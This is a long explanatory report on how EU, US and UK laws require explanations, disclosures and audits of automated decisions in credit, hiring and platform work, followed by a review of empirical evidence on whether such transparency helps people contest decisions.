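No legislature has combined subject, audience and depth as fully as a regulator could for Alice's lender, but several laws contain parts of such a scheme. Some apply in full in December 2026. Others have official start dates that legislators have since moved, or exceptions that delay their effect even longer.

### What the AI Act gives companies, authorities and the public

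The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more tiers than most such laws. It regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates machinery, and its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness, filters job applications or helps decide who gets public benefits. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A lender that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is also the provider.

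Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, what could make it risky and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's results. Strandburg had worried that an organisation's staff might be unable to find out how a contractor's software was built, and these instructions would give them at least a basic account.

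National authorities can see much more. The provider must prepare technical documentation that covers the system's design, training data and test results, and keep it for ten years. The authorities that enforce the Act can also examine the training data, and can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act's confidentiality rules have applied since August 2025, over two years before providers of Annex III systems have to produce the documentation.

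An amendment that took effect in July 2026 extends the simplified form for this documentation to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. A credit agency could stay within those limits and still score most of a country's adults, so the number of employees is a poor guide to how much an authority needs to know.

The amendment also changed how equality bodies and similar public bodies get documents. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they ask the authority that enforces the AI Act, which must provide the documents without undue delay and obtain them from the company if necessary. They can still ask a company directly if another law gives them that power. Otherwise, they will depend on how quickly the authority responds.

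Under the EU AI Act, the public will get a database of high-risk systems. For most Annex III systems, the provider must enter the purpose, a short description of the data and operating logic, and the instructions for use. Systems for policing, migration and border control go in a section closed to the public. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register and include summaries of their impact assessments. A private lender doesn't have to register its use of a credit-scoring system. It must assess how the system might affect people's rights and notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it doesn't have to publish them.

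Under the amended EU AI Act, authorities can still obtain some information that providers no longer have to publish. A provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must still register it in the Act's database. The original Act also required the provider to publish a short summary of its grounds, but the amendment deleted that requirement. The provider must still document its assessment, and an authority can request it, but a journalist who searches the database will learn only which exception the provider relied on.

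Deployers will also have to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, from the European Commission's guide to the Act, separately requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. People learn from these notices that the software exists, but the article gives the representatives no right to inspect it.

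### Why most of this has to wait

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and many national authorities were late, the amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the instructions, the technical documentation, the registration duties and the notices to affected people and workers.

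The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A recital adds that a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before that date can keep selling the same model afterwards. A company could therefore sell a scoring model to one bank in November 2027 and to ten more in 2028 without preparing the documentation. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

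This seems sensible for a machine that a factory bought years ago, but it suits scoring models less well. A lender could keep an old model because replacing it would bring new duties, and its customers could not tell which rules applied to them.

Supervision has moved faster in some places than in others. After the amendment came out in July, the Future of Privacy Forum counted only five countries that had fully notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Notifications from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain depended on final national decisions. The Commission's AI Office gained stronger powers over some systems, including the ability to order a company to keep its records. Such an order would prevent companies from deleting evidence when it suits them, as Pasquale feared they would, but the AI Office's new role doesn't cover banks'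 credit-scoring systems.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The original proposal for the AI Act gave individuals no right to an explanation. The Commission thought that testing, risk management and human oversight would prevent most harm, and that people could use existing laws if something still went wrong. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, describes how the right entered the final text with little discussion.

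Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision relies on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can create exceptions, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

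Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so it can cover decisions in which software only advises a person. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body whose software picks out suspected fraudsters for officials to investigate. The GDPR right would not cover most such arrangements. Article 86 also doesn't require the use of personal data, so it could cover a workplace system that relies on other information.

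The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. CK, whose case the Court of Justice decided in 2025, would gain little from it because the GDPR already gives her a right to an explanation. Article 86 would be more useful to someone refused a loan by an officer who gave a score some weight but did not rely on it heavily.

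AlgoSoc worries that companies will avoid the right by claiming that their systems perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. This is a real danger for some software, such as programs that check work an official has already finished. But the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people, so a credit agency could not easily avoid the right this way.

The Act gives less detail about what an explanation must contain. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the Court's interpretation of "meaningful" in CK's case should also guide Article 86. In BEUC's view, an explanation would have to give people enough information to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to an authority under Article 85. That might include whether anyone had supervised the system and whether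 its developers had tested it properly.

The argument from purpose is reasonable, since a right to complain is hard to use without knowing what went wrong. But Article 86 covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could tell Alice that its software had recommended refusal because of her missing payments, and that an officer had agreed. That explanation seems to fit the wording, though Alice would learn nothing from it about the quality of the training data. If the lender bought the system, it may not know much about the data either.

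BEUC also wants guidelines that encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. These would be useful because Article 86 sets no deadline for an answer. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) makes the more basic objection that explanations of complex models are too unreliable to help people challenge unfair decisions. He would allow full automation only with models that people can interpret. That objection has less force against an account of the software's role, which a lender can give without interpreting the model.

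Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. But Article 6, which makes the Annex III systems high-risk, does not apply to them until December 2027. An applicant could argue that she does not need Article 6, because Article 86 refers directly to Annex III. The lender could reply that no system is high-risk yet, and that Article 111 excludes existing systems until someone significantly changes them. The lender seems to have the better argument. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 if the GDPR also covered her case.

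### Platforms, auditors and researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It covers decisions by online services, such as removing a post or suspending an account, and has extra rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It distinguishes between audiences more fully than the other laws do, but it doesn't cover loans or phone contracts.

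When a platform removes or demotes a user's post, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction begins. The statement must give the facts, the rule the post allegedly broke, whether software detected the post or made the decision, and how to appeal. The platform does not have to explain how the software judged the post. It must also explain the main factors behind its recommendations and tell users why they are seeing a particular advert.

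The public can read regular reports on how much content each service removed and how often its automated tools made mistakes. Most platforms also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. The largest services must publish a searchable archive of adverts, including the main criteria used to target them and the number of people reached. Latanya Sweeney had to search for 2,184 names to find a pattern in Google's adverts. An archive could make some of that work easier, though it might not show which names people had searched for.

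The biggest services pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors get access to the relevant data and premises and must keep what they learn confidential. Each service publishes the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its own assessment of the risks the service creates. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator get the complete version, with reasons for each removal. Pasquale proposed much the same division in 2010, with officials reading the secret material and then issuing a public report.

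Researchers can also apply to the national regulator for data under Article 40. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. They must need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to fundamental rights, or to assess what a service is doing about them. If the regulator approves the request, the service must provide the data. The service has 15 days to ask for a change to the request if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative.

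The researchers must publish their results free of charge, so the public can learn from confidential data without seeing it, which a regulator's private inspection does not guarantee. Detailed rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025. A separate provision gives researchers and non-profit groups access to data already publicly accessible on the largest services.

The Commission can also require the largest services to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Pasquale thought American regulators needed this power over Google. Neil Moncrief, whose shoe shop disappeared from the first page of results, might still get no personal explanation. The duty to state reasons covers hosting services, and the DSA does not specify whether search engines count as hosting services.

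### A union with its own right to know

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. These apps can decide who gets a job, what it pays and whether someone keeps their account. The directive gives workers, their representatives and authorities the same kinds of information, but at different times and in different amounts of detail.

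No later than their first working day, workers get a concise written account of the systems that directly affect them. It must cover the types of decision the systems make or support, the main factors and their relative importance, and how the worker's data or behaviour affects the result. Workers get an update before any change that affects their working conditions, and can ask for a detailed account at any time. Applicants must get information about the systems used to recruit them before the process starts.

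Representatives get the detailed account before the platform starts using a system, without having to ask, and again before it makes relevant changes. They also receive the platform's data protection impact assessment. This addresses one of Kaminski's main complaints about the GDPR, which doesn't require a company to share its assessment with anyone outside the company. Authorities can demand the detailed account at any time.

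Representatives may find a description of an algorithm as hard to use as an individual worker would, so the directive lets them choose an expert to help them examine it. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, provided that the expense is proportionate. The directive is a rare example of a law that provides some of the expert help Vredenburgh wanted for people who receive explanations.

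A worker can also ask for an explanation of any decision that software makes or supports. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review and should get a reply within two weeks. An Uber driver would not have to prove that no human took part in the decision, which is often the first obstacle under the GDPR.

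The rights depend on national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that the German government was still drafting its law in May. In August, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The main provisions of the Czech draft were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Workers in at least Germany and the Czech Republic could not count on having the new rights by the deadline.

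A directive generally does not bind a private company until a country turns it into national law. If a country is late in doing so, a worker there still has her GDPR rights but normally cannot enforce the directive's additional rights against the platform. The Commission can sue the country, but the case may take years.

The AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, according to a provision reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm. A country could extend the Platform Work Directive's tiers to warehouses and offices, but according to DLA Piper, Germany had no plans to extend the directive beyond platform work.

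### What American lenders must say

In the United States, the older credit laws are still among the clearest examples of a duty to give reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell her which bureau supplied the report and that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must also give her the score and the main factors that lowered it.

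Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. This duty applies whether or not a human made the decision, unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation.

Neither law fills the gap that Pasquale finds when lenders use their own data, because the customer gets reasons but not the records behind them. The standard forms for giving reasons leave another gap. The sample form in the federal rules has boxes for familiar problems, such as "length of residence" and "limited credit experience", and a line for anything else. None of these boxes would tell Alice that she had visited too few serious news sites. If that was a principal reason, the lender should write it on the extra line, but a busy company has an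 incentive to choose the nearest box instead.

Under the official commentary on those rules, a lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived there too briefly. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. This keeps notices short, but CK would have learned little from four such labels. The Court of Justice expects a company to explain how it used a person's data to reach the result.

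The same rules require lenders to keep an application and the recorded information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the consumer their decision. If she complains, the evidence should still exist for regulators and courts to use. Neither credit law entitles an outside researcher to see it.

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, many mortgage lenders report each application, including the applicant's race, the area and whether they made the loan. Regulators get the full records, and the public gets a version that leaves out details that might identify people, such as credit scores. A journalist can use the public version to compare refusal rates between neighbourhoods without asking applicants for their refusal letters. No similar federal database covers credit cards or car loans.

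### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it. The rules apply when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human judgment in important decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care or financial services. An employee counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than the GDPR's "solely", but it still leaves out decisions in which a careful employee uses the software's output only as advice.

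Before using the software, businesses must tell people what it is for, how it works and which kinds of personal information affect its output. People can often opt out, with exceptions such as when a business offers an appeal to a human. Afterwards they can ask how the software processed their information and how the business used the result. Businesses can withhold trade secrets from both explanations. The rules do not require them to give the withheld material to a regulator first, which the Court of Justice does require in the EU.

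Businesses must assess the risks of these systems and send a summary to the state's privacy regulator, with the first summaries due in April 2028. The public does not get the assessments, but the regulator or the state attorney general can demand a full one, which the business must provide within 30 days.

Lenders were prominent in the debate over these rules, but the underlying privacy law exempts much of the information that federal credit and financial privacy laws already cover. A Californian refused a mortgage may therefore still have to rely on the federal notice, so job applicants and tenants have more to gain from the rules.

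Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, covers software that "materially influences" consequential decisions, so it can apply even when a person makes the final choice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027 for the law and the rights it creates, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

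*Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, by the security company Bright Defense, describes the law's two stages of disclosure. A company must first give a clear notice before software influences a decision about a person. If the result is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain the person's rights and say how to request technical details. This is close to an approach the Court of Justice left open in CK's case, giving a short answer first and more detail on request.

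DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement law removed a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a company now has less reason to compare how its software treats different groups, and without that comparison it has nothing to disclose about group harm. According to Mondaq, only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so someone who gets an inadequate explanation must rely on that office to act.

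### Britain after the change

British data protection law used to restrict solely automated decisions in the same way as the GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that approach on 5 February 2026. Companies can now make such decisions for a much wider range of reasons if they have safeguards, though stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, and notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

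The safeguards all concern the person affected. A company must give her information about the decision, let her comment on it, provide human intervention if she wants it, and let her contest the result. The safeguards do not expressly require the company to explain the reasons for the decision. She can still use her right of access to request meaningful information about the logic involved, but British courts do not have to follow the Court of Justice's 2025 interpretation of those words.

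A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which should make it harder to count an employee who approves decisions without reviewing them. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. They can also add to the safeguards, so a future government could require specific reasons without a new Act. The ICO opened a consultation on its guidance in March 2026.

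The police can withhold the usual information and other safeguards when necessary to protect an investigation or for a few similar reasons. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never learn that the decision was automated, and the only person who checks it may work for the force that used the software.

For the intelligence services, a decision is automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside these rules if an official could have intervened, even if that official never looked at the file. Edwards and Veale already doubted that anyone could use a right to an explanation against these services, and the new definition adds to the reasons for doubt.

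### Who gets what

The table covers the main disclosures to people judged by software and to outsiders who might check it. It leaves out disclosures to the companies that buy the software, to whom the AI Act's instructions for use matter most.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Person affected | Representatives | Auditors and researchers | Authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: Article 86 formally applies; most Annex III duties start in December 2027 | Notice; explanation on request | Notice to workers' representatives | No general access | Technical documents, training data and sometimes source code | Database entries |
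| Digital Services Act: in force | Reasons for restrictions; information about adverts and recommendations | No separate access | Annual audits; data for approved researchers | Full audit reports and explanations of algorithms | Reports, decisions database and advert archives |
| Platform Work Directive: deadline passed on 2 December; national laws late in some countries | Short account at the start; more detail and explanations on request | Detailed account before use; impact assessment; expert help | Only an expert helping representatives | Detailed account on request | None |
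| US federal credit laws: in force | Main reasons for a refusal; credit report and score where used | None | None | Records available to enforcement agencies | Mortgage data only |
| California: rules in force; existing users must comply by January 2027 | Notice before use; information about logic and result on request | None | None | Risk summaries; full assessments on request | None |
| Colorado: due to start in January 2027 | Notice before use; account within 30 days of a bad result | None | None | Attorney general enforces the law | None |
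| UK: in force since February 2026 | Information about the decision and a chance to contest it | None | None | Regulator's general investigative powers | None |

These laws most often leave out independent auditors and researchers. Only the Digital Services Act gives them a substantial right of their own, and that right applies only to the largest online services. A researcher who wanted to test whether Alice's lender guesses more often about people from poor districts would need the lender's cooperation or a regulator's help. The researcher could also ask hundreds of refused applicants for their letters, but few would mention the guesses.

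## Do explanations, access rights and audits work in practice?

Even if a researcher persuaded hundreds of refused applicants to share their letters, she would learn what lenders tell people, but not whether this information helps them. Most experiments on explanations don't settle this either, because the volunteers judge a model's predictions about other people or about houses, which puts them in the loan officer's position rather than Alice's.

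### Do readers understand the model better?

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 236 people into four groups and asked them to estimate house prices with a model's help. One group got no explanation, and another got scores showing how much each feature of the house mattered. A third got an ordinary counterfactual, with a single set of changes to those features. The last group got an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature, such as a floor area of 90 to 110 square metres instead of exactly 97.

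Participants first saw the model's prediction for a house and the explanation, then guessed the true price. Only the group with intervals did significantly better than the group with no explanation. The group with ordinary counterfactuals did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Participants then guessed what the model would predict for other houses, and none of the explanations made them better at this.

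The second task is closer to what a refused applicant needs, since she wants to know how the model will treat her next application. The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual might be enough for CK, and this experiment gives some reason to doubt that. But nobody in the experiment had lost anything, and someone refused a mortgage would probably read more carefully.

Counterfactuals did worse in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a 2025 study in which people assessed loan applications. Participants who received counterfactuals said they understood the information about the AI less well than those who saw its output without an explanation. They also found their explanations harder to understand than participants who got a list of important factors found theirs. Six participants nevertheless described counterfactuals as helpful and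 easy to read, so the format may suit some readers much better than others. Röber and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that only 7 percent of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactuals test it on users.

### Fairer, or only more convincing?

Explanations seem to make automated decisions feel fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations significantly narrow the gap between how fair people think human and automated decisions are. It also warns that too much information can overload readers. Perceived fairness may satisfy a company that mainly wants fewer complaints, but people can feel fairly treated by a system that discriminates against them.

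Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, deliberately built a discriminatory model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, using data on about 20,000 real candidates. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in every group pass, the model was right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

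Eighty-three people each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but none of the added information revealed that the model used only race and gender.

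People in the third group agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, against 70 percent in the other two. They also trusted it more than the first group did. On a seven-point scale for racial fairness, the first group gave the model 3.9, and both groups with more information gave it 4.8. Twelve of the 28 people in the first group noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

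This was a small online experiment with an extreme model, and the differences on gender bias and general ethics could have been due to chance. But it suggests that Alice might complain less if the lender sent her everything at Pasquale's Level IV, both because the deleted newspaper visits would be harder to find and because she might trust the model more.

Other experiments have tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. With a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to the suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 73 percent of the time when it was wrong. Experienced users were somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, switching 51 and 37 percent of the time.

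*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two experiments on predictive policing in which no type of explanation made people better at trusting the software only when they should. In one of the experiments, one type of explanation did make people say they trusted the software more. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its experiment, 48 people made parole decisions and received explanations of the AI's fairness. But they agreed with the AI 57 percent of the time with the explanations and 59 percent without them, which is not a significant difference.

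These results are hard to combine because researchers measure trust in different ways. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all. Still, explanations clearly can produce misplaced trust, and this is a bigger risk for an applicant than for a loan officer. A colleague or an auditor may correct an officer who trusts a bad model, but an applicant who trusts it probably won't complain, and perhaps nobody else will ever look at her file.

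### Do people contest decisions?

None of these experiments tracked whether people who had been refused something got the decision changed. A survey of social media users whose posts had been removed comes a little closer. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that 230 of them appealed and had difficulties with the process, while 245 did not appeal. Some of those who did not appeal didn't know how to, and others expected no reply. These people needed a form to fill in and some reason to think that somebody would read it, and a better explanation of the removal would not have helped them much.

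Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann sent access requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Vendors fulfilled between 15 and 53 percent of the requests, depending on the round, and about a fifth to a quarter of the vendors could not be reached or never answered. Compliance was lower in the last round than when the GDPR began to apply.

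In a 2018 study by René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten, members of the public sent organisations more than a hundred requests for their data and shared the replies. Many organisations broke the rules, and participants thought they learned little about how their data was being used. The replies became more useful when people compared answers to similar requests, which is what Kaminski hoped journalists and campaigners would do. Both studies mainly tested whether people could get their data, which is easier to supply than an explanation. They also came too early to show how companies have responded to the judgment in CK's case.

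### The Uber and Ola drivers

About a dozen drivers for Uber and its Indian competitor Ola have tested the right to an explanation more thoroughly than anyone except CK. The drivers, nearly all British, went to court in Amsterdam, where both companies had subsidiaries. They were supported by a union and by Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data.

The drivers suing Ola asked for the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it kept on them, and for information about how it allocated rides. Some of those suing Uber had lost their accounts. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of their appeal, Uber had told them they had committed fraud, and they could no longer earn through the app.

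In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Ola had used a fully automated system to deduct money from a driver's earnings. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, called the ruling the first to require an organisation to explain the logic of a fully automated decision under the GDPR. LatestLaws reported that the court also told Ola to give drivers personal data used in the fraud scores and anonymised ratings of their performance.

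The drivers Uber had removed lost at this stage. Uber said that its employees had been involved in the decisions, and the drivers did not contest this. Under Dutch civil procedure an uncontested statement counts as proven, so the court found that the decisions weren't fully automated and that Uber owed no explanation of its algorithm. This is a serious weakness in a right that depends on how a decision was made, because a driver who has received only a notice has little basis for disputing a company's account of its own staff. He may need the information he is asking for to show that he is entitled to it.

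A month later, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers in a separate case (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The drivers won by default because Uber had not defended the case, so the order is poor evidence that explanations help people get their work back.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, it found that several of the companies' practices met the test for automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the court rejected the argument that disclosure would endanger security and reveal trade secrets, though its title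 is misleading because the case was about data, not employment status. Uber had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. This is similar to the standard the Court of Justice adopted two years later.

Two Uber drivers, one in Britain and one in Portugal, won their appeal but still did not get the explanation they had sued for. In October 2023, two and a half years after the first rulings, a court found that Uber had failed to comply in their cases. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties and another €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

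The rulings may have helped other people more, because later claimants can cite what the appeal court said about fraud scores and trade secrets. This partly supports Kaminski, who values individual rights partly because they benefit other people. But the drivers had help from a union, a non-profit and lawyers, and Edwards and Veale had predicted that people without such help would rarely succeed.

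### New York's bias audits

Much of the evidence on published audits comes from New York City. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it independently audited every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Auditors compare how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law allows any result as long as the employer publishes it.

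In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audits, covering about 5 percent of the employers, and 13 notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, only 267 of the employers had open jobs covered by the law when a student visited, and 14 of those, also about 5 percent, had posted an audit.

The other 95 percent have not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such software, and some may have posted an audit that a student couldn't find within the 30 minutes allowed. Others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them, because it covers software only if the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and have different duties, depending on how each describes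 its hiring. Outsiders can't tell which of the 95 percent are breaking the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its name from this problem.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Just over half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, always in comparisons that involved race.

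The audits were poor evidence for or against bias. In 83 percent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could have fallen below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, a deliberately extreme assumption. The figure dropped to 28 percent if those applicants resembled the known ones. Some auditors had used made-up data, in one case with scores from a random number generator. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same software, so candidates often couldn't tell whether an audit included any applicants to the company they were interested in.

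Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement by the city. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible city department that showed why there had been so little. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

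Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it concerned. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in the law's survival, but their summary is unflattering to everyone involved. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

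The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. The public audits had therefore helped in one way, by letting outsiders compile lists that an authority could check. But an employer who published nothing would not have been on those lists, so the companies most likely to be checked were those that had at least tried to comply.

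The department may now become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more staff and money, a new research division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. It is too early to know whether any applicant will benefit.

### Registers, impact assessments and platform data

Public registers of government software have produced documents, though often slowly. British government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 had appeared by January 2025. Canada requires federal departments to publish the results of an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire they complete about their own systems. Counting these documents shows only how many departments have filled in a form.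 To learn whether the forms did any good, researchers would have to find out what departments changed because of them or what members of the public did after reading them.

Even researchers working with public bodies can find it hard to describe the systems those bodies use. In *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023) describe trying to write accounts that ordinary people could follow of systems at Britain's welfare department, its health service and the BBC. They had less information than the organisations did and were often unsure whether it was correct, and the work needed more time and money than they expected such projects to have. Someone reading a register entry alone has none of the help they had. They recommend stronger legal rights to information and a say for outsiders in what organisations disclose.

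Researchers who want data from online platforms have met resistance too. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome to request publicly accessible data. That December it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing such access. These cases show that a regulator will defend researchers' access, whereas New York's department did little to defend access for applicants. The separate route to confidential data opened only in October 2025, and a research project can easily take longer than the time since then to get from application to results.

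### Where disclosure has corrected something

Some of the best evidence that people can get errors corrected comes from one of the oldest access rights, the right to see one's credit report. In the FTC study that Pasquale relies on, credit bureaus fixed mistakes that had distorted some people's scores. A researcher helped participants review their reports, and the law gave them a procedure for disputes. A mistaken late payment is much easier to recognise than a bad inference. A refused applicant who receives only three reasons and a telephone number from a company lacks these advantages.

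Public testing has worked as well, at least once. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of face-analysis software from three companies, all of which misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three again, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from two companies not named in the first study still misjudged the gender of more than a fifth of these women. This suggests the publicity made a difference, though five companies are too few to be sure. The researchers chose the test and named the companies, whereas in New York employers decide whether they need an audit and hire the auditor.

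For most of the other transparency mechanisms, there are documents and court orders but no data on whether decisions improved. Inspections by supervisory authorities are especially hard to judge because much of what the authorities learn, and some of what they persuade companies to change, stays confidential.

### A better test

A good test of explanations would involve real applicants and count how many wrong decisions were corrected. A lender could randomly send refused applicants one of several letters. Some would get the usual notice, others a counterfactual, and others a two-page account like the one Alice needed, with or without a call from an adviser. One letter might also include the uncertainty of the model's prediction. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, a measure of uncertainty isn't really an explanation, but it could still help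 someone argue that the decision should be overturned.

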